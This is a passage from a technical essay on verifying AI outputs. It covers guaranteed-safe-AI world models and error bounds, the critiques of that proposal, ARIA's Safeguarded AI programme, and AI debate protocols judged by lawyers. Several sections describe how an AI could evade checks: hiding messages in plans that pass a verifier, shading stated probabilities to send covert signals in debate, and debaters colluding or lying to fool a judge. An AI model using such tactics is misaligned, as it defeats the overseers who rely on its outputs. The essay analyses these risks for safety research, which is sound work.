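The crew expected a crosswind and touched down on the right leg first, 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The left leg touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. During those nine seconds, the aircraft was on the ground but failed the test, because the left leg carried no weight and the right wheels skimmed over the water without spinning up. The wheel brakes, which also depended on wheel speed, began to work about four seconds after the left leg came down.

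In Jackson and Zave's terms, R was that the spoilers and reversers should be available exactly when the aircraft is on the ground. S made them available exactly when the aircraft passed the test, and W was the assumption that it passes the test exactly when it is on the ground. The software obeyed S throughout, and W was false for nine seconds. A formal proof that the code implemented S would have been correct and would have made no difference. (The investigators put the main blame on the crew's decisions after a warning of sudden wind changes, and listed the aircraft's design among the contributing factors.)

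False assumptions also cause trouble in software that controls nothing physical. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and three colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. Each had a machine-checked proof. The researchers found 16 bugs by reading the code and running tests. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system and the network, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. For instance, Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice, but Chapar used a network protocol that can.

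The team found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered, so the proofs had worked. The 16 bugs they did find were concentrated in a small part of the code, and they built a testing tool that could detect 13 of them. People who verify software can therefore focus their search for bugs. This is harder with a hospital supply plan, because nearly all of it involves interacting with things outside the proof.

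The philosopher James Fetzer had argued in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that no amount of care could close this gap. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a machine is a causal process. Only observation can show whether the machine behaves as the logic requires, and it can make this likely but can't prove it. Ten computer scientists replied in a letter, calling the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and complaining that it attacked claims the field did not make. The logician Jon Barwise was more sympathetic and accepted the gap between the proof and the machine, but he pointed out that the same gap exists between all applied mathematics and its subject.

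Fetzer was right that W is never a theorem, but how likely W is to be true varies greatly from case to case. Engineers have tested billions of chips to check that a processor adds correctly, but nobody has comparable evidence about how one distributor will treat one customer in a shortage.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed applying this kind of proof to powerful AI systems. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under the proposal, the AI's outputs reach the world only through a gatekeeper, which requires a guarantee that each output is safe. The guarantee requires a world model, which describes mathematically how actions lead to consequences, a safety specification, which defines the acceptable consequences, and a verifier, which checks the output against both.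 The world model corresponds to Jackson and Zave's W, the safety specification (despite its name) to their requirement R, and the AI's plan to their specification S.

The guarantee can be weaker than a proof of perfect safety, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate that provably approaches such a limit as the computer runs for longer. But the world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, if necessary by overestimating it. For the hospital plan, those effects would include the old distributor closing the depot that serves the hospices.

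Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

| | Lowest grade | A grade in between | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | 3: cause-and-effect models that human experts have fully audited | 5: none needed, because the specification covers all possible worlds |
| Specification (0–7) | None | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
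| Verifier (0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | 6: testing that would cover every input if it ran forever | 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

They consider a guarantee strong only if the verifier reaches grade 8 or above. But the grades are separate, and a high one can't make up for a low one. A grade 9 verifier could give the pharmacist a proof that a plan is safe in a grade 1 world model, which is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect.

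A single system can also mix grades. The claim that the hospital's orders add up to its demand table needs no world model, since it would be true in any world. A model of the warehouse's refrigeration could rest on well-tested physics. For people and companies, the proposal recommends nondeterminism, which means listing possible behaviours without giving them probabilities and requiring the plan to be safe under all of them. For example, the model might allow a lorry to be up to three days late rather than predict when it will arrive.

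### How a model's errors add up

A proof about a model supports a claim about reality only when combined with a bound on the model's error. Dalrymple and colleagues give the basic calculation in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The same reasoning works for models that predict probabilities. Let δ be the largest difference, at any step, between the probability the model gives an event and the event's real probability (the total variation distance). If the model gives tomorrow's delivery a 2 per cent chance of failing and the real chance is 2.1 per cent, then δ is at least 0.001.

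Now imagine carrying out the plan twice from the same starting point, once in the model and once in reality. Since the two sets of probabilities differ by at most δ, it is possible to pair up their random outcomes so that both runs take the same first step except with probability δ. As long as the runs have stayed together, the same is true of the next step. Over H steps, the probability that they separate at some point is therefore at most δ + δ + … + δ, or Hδ. Harm can happen in reality but not in the model only if the runs have separated, so

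P(harm in reality) ≤ P(harm in the model) + Hδ

Suppose a verifier proves that a 500-step plan has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in the model, and δ is 0.001, so every prediction the model makes is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point. The chance of harm in reality is then at most 0.000001 + 500 × 0.001, or 0.500001, which is about 50%. Almost all of that figure comes from the model's possible errors, so proving that the plan causes no harm in the model would barely change it.

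Multiplying instead of adding gives a slightly better limit, 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39 per cent. No calculation that uses only δ and H can do better, because if every step carries a 0.001 chance of a disaster that the model leaves out, the real probability of disaster over 500 steps equals this limit. For the hospital's 10,000 steps, Hδ is 10, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1. Keeping the added probability of disaster over 500 steps to one in a million would require a δ of at most two in a billion.

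This is a worst case, and many errors do no harm. A model can be wrong about which lorry makes a delivery without affecting any patient. Errors that exaggerate the danger do not weaken the guarantee either, which is the advantage of nondeterminism. If the model allows deliveries to be up to three days late, and none is later than that, leaving the exact day unspecified adds nothing to δ.

### Who could establish δ

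The verifier cannot establish δ, because it works entirely inside the model. The alternative is to compare the model with past records, which takes a lot of data even in the simplest case. If the model predicts that a delivery always arrives, the hospital would need about 3,000 deliveries without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the real failure rate is below 0.001. With one delivery a day, that takes more than eight years. To be equally confident that the rate is below two in a billion, the hospital would need about 1.5 billion deliveries without a failure.

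The records must also come from conditions like those in which the plan will run, and the plan itself changes those conditions. The new distributor built its record before it had to supply a whole hospital group. If two neighbouring groups also switch to it, that record becomes an even worse guide. Dalrymple and colleagues advise assuming that such shifts will happen, because the use of powerful AI creates situations without precedent. They note, for example, that people may drive more aggressively around driverless cars once they are used to them, which would undermine safety figures from earlier tests.

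The problem gets worse because the AI searches through many plans for one that the verifier will accept. If the model omits a danger, plans that run into it will look safer or cheaper than they are, and the search will tend to favour them. A model with a small average error may therefore have a large error on the plan the AI picks, even if the AI isn't trying to deceive anyone. The value of δ has to hold in every situation this plan could lead to, including ones nobody has observed.

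An engineer could probably establish a small δ for a refrigerator, and a pharmacist could list the important assumptions about the distributor. Forecasters could estimate how likely those assumptions are to hold, but those estimates would not be guaranteed limits. Nobody could honestly certify that a model of the distributor in a winter shortage is accurate to two parts in a billion, or even to one in a thousand.

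The proposal therefore includes further defences. While the plan is running, a monitor can compare events with the model's predictions and switch to a simpler backup system if they diverge. The verifier can also approve the plan for only a short period at a time. A period of ten steps with δ = 0.001 per step adds only 0.01 to the risk, but fifty such periods in a row add 0.5 unless the check at the end of each one catches the model's errors before they cause harm.

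A design called the black-box simplex architecture is meant to ensure this. The AI stays in control only while the verifier can show that, after the next couple of steps, a backup controller could still return the system to safety. The hospital could do something similar by moving one ward at a time, keeping the old distributor under contract and holding six weeks of stock. The pharmacist would then need to establish only that the wards could switch back, which is much easier than predicting the whole winter. But this too is a claim about the world, and it would be false if the old distributor closed its depot because the plan had taken away most of its orders.

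### The critics and the reply

Andrew Dickson's essay and Zac Hatfield-Dodds's talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* are two of the most detailed critiques of the proposal. Hatfield-Dodds maintains a software-testing library with about a million users and attended the workshop where the proposal took shape. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, answered both critiques in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

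Dickson's main objection, which is close to Fetzer's, is that proofs apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and people should not mistake them for guarantees about the world itself. He cites the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers formally verified its software, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a transistor would not fail. He adds that a prover would need extremely detailed data about the starting state of the world.

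Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but argues that a model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. Such a model also doesn't need complete starting data, because it does not predict one exact future.

This answers Dickson's point about data, but leaves open whether a range wide enough to be true can also be narrow enough to be useful. If a model allows other drivers to do anything, it will never be wrong about them, but no way of driving can be proved safe, since somebody could always swerve into the car. In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds calls it "risible" to claim that useful models of this sort are feasible. Ammann gives the example of Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned in a simulation that represented the soft rubber of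 the bat with three extra springs. The robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people in DeepMind's trial. As she acknowledges, the simulation has no certified limit on its error. The example is therefore evidence that a rough model can be useful, which few people doubt, but it doesn't show that anyone can put a limit on the model's errors.

The two sides also disagree about biology. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 2024 proposal's co-authors, had earlier suggested that machines that make DNA should require proof that a sequence is safe. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists do not yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Ammann thinks a cautious model could avoid most of this complexity by testing only whether a virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. She accepts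 that this test is beyond current capabilities and would also block some useful gene therapies. The test would cover only infection, and toxins can do harm without infecting anyone.

Omohundro's answer, in another comment, is much simpler. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that a sequence is on the list. That is certainly possible, but the proof becomes easy because the board makes the difficult judgement instead, just as the hospital does when "acceptable substitute" is replaced with "on the hospital's approved list".

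Hatfield-Dodds makes this complaint about the whole proposal. He thinks it hasn't solved the problem of showing that an AI is safe, but only "moved it around a bit". Someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the world, and he would rather they spent the time studying the threats directly. The reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and this one at least writes them down where other people can examine them. That is an advantage over testing an AI and hoping that the tests resemble its later use. But an explicit assumption can still be false in a particular case, as W was at Warsaw.

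Dalrymple and colleagues argue more boldly that good world models must be possible. They reason that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This is not fully convincing, because an AI might succeed by correcting its course as it went along, without a model that anyone could write down and audit. It would also need to find only one route to its goal, while a proof of safety has to cover every way things could go wrong.

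Some of the objections concern things the proposal does not require. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small AI model has billions of internal numbers, far too many for current verification tools. Ammann largely agrees, but the proposal does not require anyone to verify those numbers, just as the sum-check verifier does not need to inspect the prover. Dickson accuses the proposal's supporters of promising failure rates of zero, and he can quote Tegmark and Omohundro in support. But the 2024 proposal also allows guarantees such as "at most a 1 per cent chance", although Hδ has to be added to these bounds as well.

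Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could help, though people would then have to trust the hardware.

An AI could also hide a harmful message or side effect in a plan that passes every check. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then choose only between giving that answer and giving none, which would convey one bit of information. This could work for some mathematical problems, but a supply plan has a vast number of acceptable versions. Choosing freely among even a million of them would let the AI convey about 20 bits. The reply suggests limiting that freedom where uniqueness is impossible.

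The most damaging criticism, made by Hatfield-Dodds in his comment, is that supporters cite closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general-purpose AI when they argue that it is necessary. Ammann concedes much of this. She recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots or for problems that depend on what individual people do in ways that do not average out. She also argues that many narrow applications, such as secure software and protected infrastructure, would together reduce the danger from AI considerably.

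The hospital plan is a supply chain, but only part of it fits her description. Demand for a common drug averages out across thousands of patients, so a model can predict it well. Averaging doesn't help predict whom the new distributor will supply first in a shortage, because that is a single decision by a few managers.

Hatfield-Dodds has also bet $10,000 against $1,000 on a test of physical security. He wins if, by the end of 2026, nobody has designed a mechanical lock with a formal proof that it cannot be picked and made at least three copies. If someone has, and experts try and fail to pick the locks by the end of 2027, his opponent wins. Even for a lock, which is far simpler than a distributor, the people involved had to discuss what would count as picking it.

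### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest practical test of these ideas is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. David Dalrymple, the 2024 proposal's first author, set up the programme and is now its technical adviser, and Ammann has taken over as director. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

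The programme has since changed its plans. In its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann (2026) explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized AI systems and moved the money into tools for writing and checking formal models. It also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity its main application.

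In May 2026 ARIA opened a £20 million call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026). The agency plans to fund three to six teams that will use AI to build critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. AI can now do much of the proving, which used to take a prohibitive amount of human effort. People spent about 27 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, with only 9,300 lines of code.

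ARIA argues for starting with cybersecurity because the world model can be small. The call covers only attacks made by sending data to a computer, so the assumptions are mostly about how code runs on hardware. It leaves out deceived employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels such as power use. ARIA estimates that the remaining attacks account for 30 to 40 per cent of the cost of cybercrime.

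Even within these limits, ARIA warns that a specification may be incomplete, that the list of possible attacks may omit real ones, and that assumptions about the underlying system may fail in use. Fonseca and colleagues found their bugs in much the same places. An independent team will therefore spend one week of every eight-week cycle trying to break what the others have verified. Ammann likewise writes that, as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but thought that modelling and specification would be harder.

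The programme has yet to demonstrate its central idea. The revised thesis defines success as producing convincing examples by the programme's end in late 2027. The thesis's main evidence that verified software can withstand determined attackers comes from HACMS, an earlier American military project whose verified components withstood attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The first cybersecurity projects were due to start in September 2026, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* (2026) gave 30 November as the date for notifying autumn applicants of the outcome. ARIA has not yet announced which teams it will fund.

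In one of the earlier projects, which is very close to the hospital's problem, a team led by the start-up HASH is studying how AI could make pharmaceutical supply chains more reliable. ARIA reports that the team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and begun working with companies on possible applications. ARIA does not report a supply plan with a proven guarantee, or a measurement of how far the models' predictions differ from the behavior of actual supply chains.

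## Human judgement as the base case: checking a contract by debate

No model fully captures how a distributor will behave in a shortage, but a contract with that distributor is easier to assess because its meaning depends largely on how people read it. Suppose an AI drafts the hospital group's contract with its new distributor. The draft has 2,048 passages, and it counts as correct only if contract lawyers would judge every passage correct. This definition removes the need for a world model, because the leaf facts are now human judgements. The group can get any one of these judgements by asking a lawyer, but it can't afford to get all of them for every draft.

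Brown-Cohen and colleagues use laws and contracts to motivate their work on debate, noting that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving add the case of Robert Moses, who never held elected office in New York but put a few key phrases into state laws that gave him enormous personal power. The legislators who passed the laws didn't realize the phrases did this. Spot checks are a poor defence against such a drafter, because a lawyer who reads 20 of the 2,048 passages at random has about a 1 per cent chance of seeing the bad one.

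### Why the sum-check protocol fails

The sum-check protocol can catch a single hidden error because the verifier evaluates the formula at a random point such as (10, 3), where the result depends on all the original values at once. Take just four passages, numbered (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), and let f be 1 for a passage the lawyer approves and 0 for one she rejects. Only one formula matches her four answers without raising a variable to a higher power than 1. At (10, 3) its value is

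18·f(0,0) − 27·f(0,1) − 20·f(1,0) + 30·f(1,1)

If she approves all four passages, this comes to 1. If she rejects only passage (0,0), it comes to −17. A lie about any one passage would change the result, which is what a verifier needs. But there is no passage (10, 3) to show her. She could work out the number only by judging all four passages first, or all 2,048 for the whole contract. The verifier in the original example had a formula for g and could put any numbers into it, but nobody has a formula for a lawyer's judgements.

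Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) proved in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that a cleverer protocol with one AI wouldn't help. They used the question of whether the lawyer would approve an odd number of passages, which depends on her answer for every passage. The question has no practical use to a hospital, but it makes the difficulty easy to see. A computer that could consult her freely could answer it by going through the passages one at a time and keeping count, which takes very little memory.

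Suppose the true number is 1,731, and one AI has to convince a verifier who can ask the lawyer only 20 questions. The verifier has, on average, less than a 1 per cent chance of asking about any given passage, so for at least one passage the chance must be below 1 per cent. If the lawyer changed her mind about that passage, the number would become even. The AI could send the same messages, and the verifier would notice the difference only by asking about that passage. A verifier who accepts the true claim 99 per cent of the time would therefore accept the false one at least 98 per cent of the time, so the procedure can't have both completeness and soundness.

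Chang and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every oracle. If the oracle's answers are chosen at random, then with probability 1 some problems that a computer could solve with polynomial memory have no interactive proof. Shamir's theorem, IP = PSPACE, still holds when there is no oracle, but it does not relativize, meaning that it can fail when every party can consult an oracle.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, therefore suggest as a rule of thumb that a result about interactive proofs must relativize to be relevant to AI safety, because people can answer questions but nobody can rewrite their judgement as algebra. They acknowledge that they have not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result, and that the rule applies only where something like a person does the verifying. They also accept that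 someone may find an application that breaks the rule, which they think could be good news because non-relativizing methods are often stronger. Finally, they note that a result can relativize and still be useless, since giving everyone the same oracle represents the limits of human intuition but not the limits of the AI's intuition.

### Two AIs with opposite goals

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AIs to argue against each other in front of a human judge, each trying to win. The proposal depends on the claim that, in such a debate, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

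Two AIs can settle the question that one could not. The AI that wrote the contract, the drafter, claims that the lawyer would approve 1,731 passages, 870 in the first half of the contract and 861 in the second. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and the opposing AI, the critic, picks that half. The drafter then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, the critic picks again, and after 11 rounds they reach a single passage. The lawyer reads it and decides who wins. An honest drafter wins whichever parts the critic picks, because all its numbers are true, while a lying drafter always leaves at least one false number for an honest critic to pick. Irving and colleagues describe the same method for counting prime numbers.

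The general proof is almost as short. Any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory can take the form

∃x₁ ∀x₂ ∃x₃ ∀x₄ … H(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄, …)

that is, "there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ such that for every x₄…", ending in a check H that is quick to carry out. The drafter chooses x₁, the critic chooses x₂, and so on in turn. The judge then carries out H on the choices they made. If the statement is true, the drafter has a winning choice at every turn, and if it is false, the critic does. The judge never needs H at a point like (10, 3), so H can include questions to a lawyer without affecting the argument. Debate therefore reaches PSPACE whatever the oracle is.

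The theorem assumes that the AIs compete with each other and play perfectly. If they cooperated, they could fool the lawyer. Irving and colleagues describe the mathematics only as an analogy, and say that experiments are needed to show whether debate works with people. They also note that the judge has to be able to see the facts in dispute. Two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

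Chen and colleagues handle an oracle with one AI instead of two, but only for computations whose result would not change if a few answers were wrong.

### One disputed step

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest AI might need to do an impossible amount of work to defend a true claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a version they call doubly efficient, because the judge does little work and the honest AI does little more than it would to carry out the task once.

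The task is a program, a list of instructions in ordinary language that can include questions for people. For the contract, the program could show a lawyer each passage with any definitions it uses, and approve the contract if she accepts every passage. The debate then has three steps.

1. The drafter writes out a complete run of the program, including a prediction of the lawyer's answer to every question.
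2. The critic names one step that it considers wrong, and the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only those entries and settles the step, asking a lawyer at most one question. If the step is right, the drafter wins. If it is wrong, the critic wins.

Suppose passage 1,207 lets the distributor cancel without notice during a shortage, and a lawyer would reject it. To get the contract approved, the drafter has to write a false entry, either by predicting "yes" for the passage or by predicting "no" and then approving the contract anyway. In both cases, one entry doesn't follow from the ones before it, and the critic can find it by running the program itself. If every entry is correct, the critic loses whichever entry it names. The honest side therefore always wins, as long as lawyers give fixed answers.

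Passages also affect one another. For example, a definition on page 3 can change the meaning of a penalty on page 90. The program could include a question for every pair of passages, which would take about 2.1 million questions, or for every group of three, which would take 1.4 billion. The judge would still settle only one question, but the AIs would have to write out and check the rest, and someone would have to decide how large the groups should be. If four passages do harm only in combination and the program stops at groups of three, the critic has no false step to point to.

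The theorems also apply only to reasoning that people could check by reading all of it. Brown-Cohen and Irving argue that this excludes less than it seems to. They treat human judgement as a computation and rely on a conjecture called the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a simple standard computer can imitate any other with only a polynomial slowdown. If the conjecture is true, everything an AI works out has a version in steps that people can judge. But that version may be too long for even the AI to write. If its length is the square of the original, 100,000 steps become 10 billion. Debaters can argue over it level by level without writing it all out, but this can leave a false step that nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses this problem.

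### When lawyers disagree

Real lawyers do not all give the same answer. Suppose a contract requires "reasonable notice", and 75 per cent of contract lawyers would accept 30 days as reasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat each answer as an independent random draw, with a 75 per cent chance of "yes" every time the question is asked.

The drafter now has to state the probability of a "yes" at each step, here 0.75. It could truthfully state 0.75 every time and still record whichever answers suited it, so the two AIs generate a random number together to determine the answer. Each supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and they add the two and drop the whole-number part. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 add up to 1.43, which gives 0.43. Since this is below 0.75, the drafter records "yes" and continues. The result is perfectly random as long as at least one of the AIs draws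 its number at random. To keep the numbers secret, each AI gets the other's number from a separate copy that can't see the rest of the exchange, a technique called cross-examination.

The critic can stop the run at any step and dispute the stated probability. The judge then asks many lawyers that one question. If the share who say "yes" is too far from the drafter's figure, the critic wins; otherwise the drafter wins. If the critic never objects, the last entry in the run is the verdict.

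A dishonest drafter could still misstate every probability by slightly less than the judge can detect. How much harm this does depends on the program, so the theorem requires the program to be K-Lipschitz. If M is the program, O the real lawyers and O′ any other source of answers, then

|P(M accepts with O) − P(M accepts with O′)| < K × the largest difference between O and O′ in the probability of "yes" to any question

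With K = 3, for example, changing every probability by at most 1 percentage point changes the chance of approval by less than 3 points.

The obvious program for the contract does very badly on this test. If each passage has a 99.99 per cent chance of approval, all 2,048 pass with a probability of about 81 per cent. If the chance per passage drops to 99.98 per cent, that probability falls to 66 per cent. A drop of 0.01 percentage points per passage lowers the probability that they all pass by 15 points, so K must be at least 1,500. A program that reports one lawyer's opinion of one random passage has a K of about 1, but it would almost always miss passage 1,207.

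A better program would collect 2,001 answers about each passage and go by the majority. No lawyer would need to give these answers, because the AIs would only have to predict them. If at least 90 per cent of lawyers agree about every passage, small errors almost never change a majority, and K can be as low as 3. But if lawyers are evenly split on one passage and would accept the others, the majority on that passage is equally likely to go either way, and so is the program's verdict. The theorem then does not apply, because it covers only programs that accept with a probability above 2/3 or below 1/3. Lawyers could easily be split this way over whether a certain number of days is "reasonable notice".

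In the original paper, the judge settles a dispute by computing d = 150K, rounded up, and collecting 192 × d² × ln 100 answers to the disputed question. The critic wins if the result differs from the drafter's figure by 1/(4d) or more.

| K | Error at which the critic wins | Answers needed to one question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 percentage points | 19.9 million |
| 3 | 0.06 percentage points | 179 million |
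| 2,048 | 0.00008 percentage points | 83 trillion |

Even at K = 1, the judge needs about 20 million answers to one question. It would take 9,700 lawyers, each judging every passage of the contract once, to give that many. The answers must be independent, so asking the same lawyer repeatedly would not work. For a contract of this length, having people read all of it would take far less work.

The theorem is more impressive for very long tasks, because the number of answers depends on K and not on the length of the program. With K = 1, a trillion-step argument would need the same 20 million answers. The constants are also larger than necessary, since Hoeffding's inequality, a sharper standard bound, gives the same confidence with about 3.3 million answers. But the theorem guarantees only that the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most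 2/5. Reducing the error to 1 per cent takes a majority vote over about 130 debates, each of which could end in a dispute.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues tell readers who are unsure about the constants to trust those in their Lean version, *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*. Lean has checked that version's proof that the protocol is correct, although the version counts only oracle queries as work and defines the Lipschitz condition slightly differently from the paper. Lean can't check whether independent random draws describe lawyers' judgements well.

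### How much of a debate the judge has to read

Measuring a probability precisely takes twenty million answers, but when the answers are fixed, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge has to read, from the input and the debate together, to reach the right verdict.

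They consider a computation built from simple gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The drafter writes down the output of every gate, and the critic names one that is wrong. If there are s gates, reading the critic's choice takes log₂ s bits. The judge then reads three more, the gate's output and its two inputs, and can see whether they fit. The total is

log₂ s + 3

For a million gates, that is 23 bits. The main theorem is that debate can efficiently solve exactly those problems for which the number of bits the judge needs grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of the input's length. Strictly, these are the problems in PSPACE/poly, a version of PSPACE that allows some fixed extra information for each input length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least as many bits as the logarithm itself.

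The paper concludes that a judge needs to read only about 20 bits for a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is slightly too optimistic, since 20 is close to the minimum. If checking the debate takes a number of gates equal to the cube of the input's length, the formula gives 63 bits, which is still very little to read. An older paper, *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 1995), shows that a judge who tosses coins has to read only a fixed number of bits of the debate, whatever its length. That count, unlike the first paper's, leaves out the input, which the judge can read freely.

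These figures don't measure a lawyer's time. To decide whether a cancellation clause is fair, she has to read the clause and the definitions it uses, which together contain much more than 23 bits. The 2026 theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and it leaves open how questions about human values would affect the count.

### What people would endorse and what is true

By the theorem for fixed answers, the AI on the right side of the debate can make the judge's verdict match what the program would have concluded if lawyers had answered every question. When answers vary, it can do so with probability at least 3/5. Both guarantees hold even if its opponent has unlimited computing power and lies at any point. But a competent AI must argue for the right side. A sum-check verifier can catch a liar without a second AI's help, whereas this judge would never look at passage 1,207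 if the critic didn't mention it.

Even a perfect debate establishes only what people would endorse. Suppose 95 per cent of lawyers would approve a clause that limits the distributor's liability, because they haven't heard that a court has just ruled such clauses void. The drafter has read the ruling. If the drafter states a 5 per cent probability of approval because the clause is worthless, the critic can object, the judge will poll the lawyers, and the drafter will lose. It has to state 95 per cent to win. In this theorem, an AI is "honest" if it predicts human judgement accurately, even when that judgement is wrong.

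A better program can narrow the gap, for example by having the AIs find relevant rulings and show them to the lawyer before she answers. The original form of debate also encourages this. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one AI recommends a holiday in Bali, the other objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge therefore doesn't decide on a first impression. But the verdict is still the judge's opinion, so it will include any mistake that most judges share and no argument corrects.

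For a contract, the gap between endorsement and truth is fairly small, because a court would settle any dispute about what the contract means, and its ruling is also a human judgement. The gap is much wider for the supply plan. Every pharmacist in the country might agree that the winter deliveries will continue, and a debate could correctly establish that they agree, but the deliveries might still not arrive. When the claim is that a plan will work, the protocol tests only whether people would expect it to work, and no theorem about debate shows how often such expectations are right.

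The guarantee also covers only the verdict, not what else the judge learns during the debate. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, examine this problem in the protocol for varying answers. If the true probability is 0.75, the drafter can state 0.7505 or 0.7495 without risk of losing, and it can use the choice to send a hidden signal. Each signal carries very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The drafter can also choose which true statements to make and in what order. Holland and colleagues suggest checking several rounds together for a persistent bias. This limits the strategy they studied, but they don't claim that it stops every hidden message.

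### Learning to win

According to the debate theorems, an honest AI has a winning strategy, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason to train AIs by having them debate copies of themselves. People would settle disputes only during training. Once the AIs are in use, they would still debate, and users would trust the drafter's answer unless the critic objected. The hospital would then depend on the AIs having learned to argue well.

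In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that earlier theory largely ignores how the AIs learn from the judge's verdicts. It analyses a game in which both AIs already know how the judge will decide. In training, they have to work this out from the verdicts without ever seeing the correct answers, and a winning strategy can exist without either AI finding it. Lechner and colleagues also think an AI's main advantage over people is more likely to be knowledge of the world that people lack, such as the drafter's knowledge of the court ruling, than computing power.

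In one of their examples, the AIs repeatedly debate a single question with two possible answers. The drafter picks an answer and one of two arguments. If it picks the strong argument, the judge reaches the correct answer whatever the critic replies. If it picks the weak one, the judge follows the critic. If the critic always agrees with the drafter, a drafter that starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument wins every round, so it never has a reason to change. The drafter starts this way one time in four, so on average it is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds.

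Such a weak critic is still optimal by the usual standard, which is based only on its losses in the worst case. In that case, the drafter always has the right answer and the strong argument, so every critic loses every round. Lechner and colleagues propose judging the critic only on rounds it could have won. In this example, the critic then challenges the drafter whenever it can, and the expected number of wrong answers falls to at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

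In another example, competing AIs that meet this improved standard are still wrong in half the rounds, while cooperating ones are wrong at most once. The competing drafter fails because it keeps guessing at random on a question that the judge has already answered. The standard permits this because the drafter would have done just as badly on a different set of questions, so the example is better evidence against the standard than against competition. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training cooperative AIs may be a promising alternative, but their analysis assumes that both AIs have the goal of finding the right answer, and the critic was added because the drafter might not.

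The results on unreliable judges are harder to dismiss. In one case, if the judge is always right, cooperating AIs make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many rounds they play. If the judge errs in a third of the rounds, the verdicts can become useless as evidence, and the AIs are then wrong half the time whatever strategy they use.

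## Random spot checks with a single AI

Debate protects the hospital only if one of the two AIs argues for the truth. Chen and colleagues find this assumption worrying, and add that debate also needs two equally able AIs with the right incentives to argue. They went back to a single AI, which nobody has to trust, and asked what it can still prove when some of the facts come from an oracle such as a pharmacist.

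### When every answer matters

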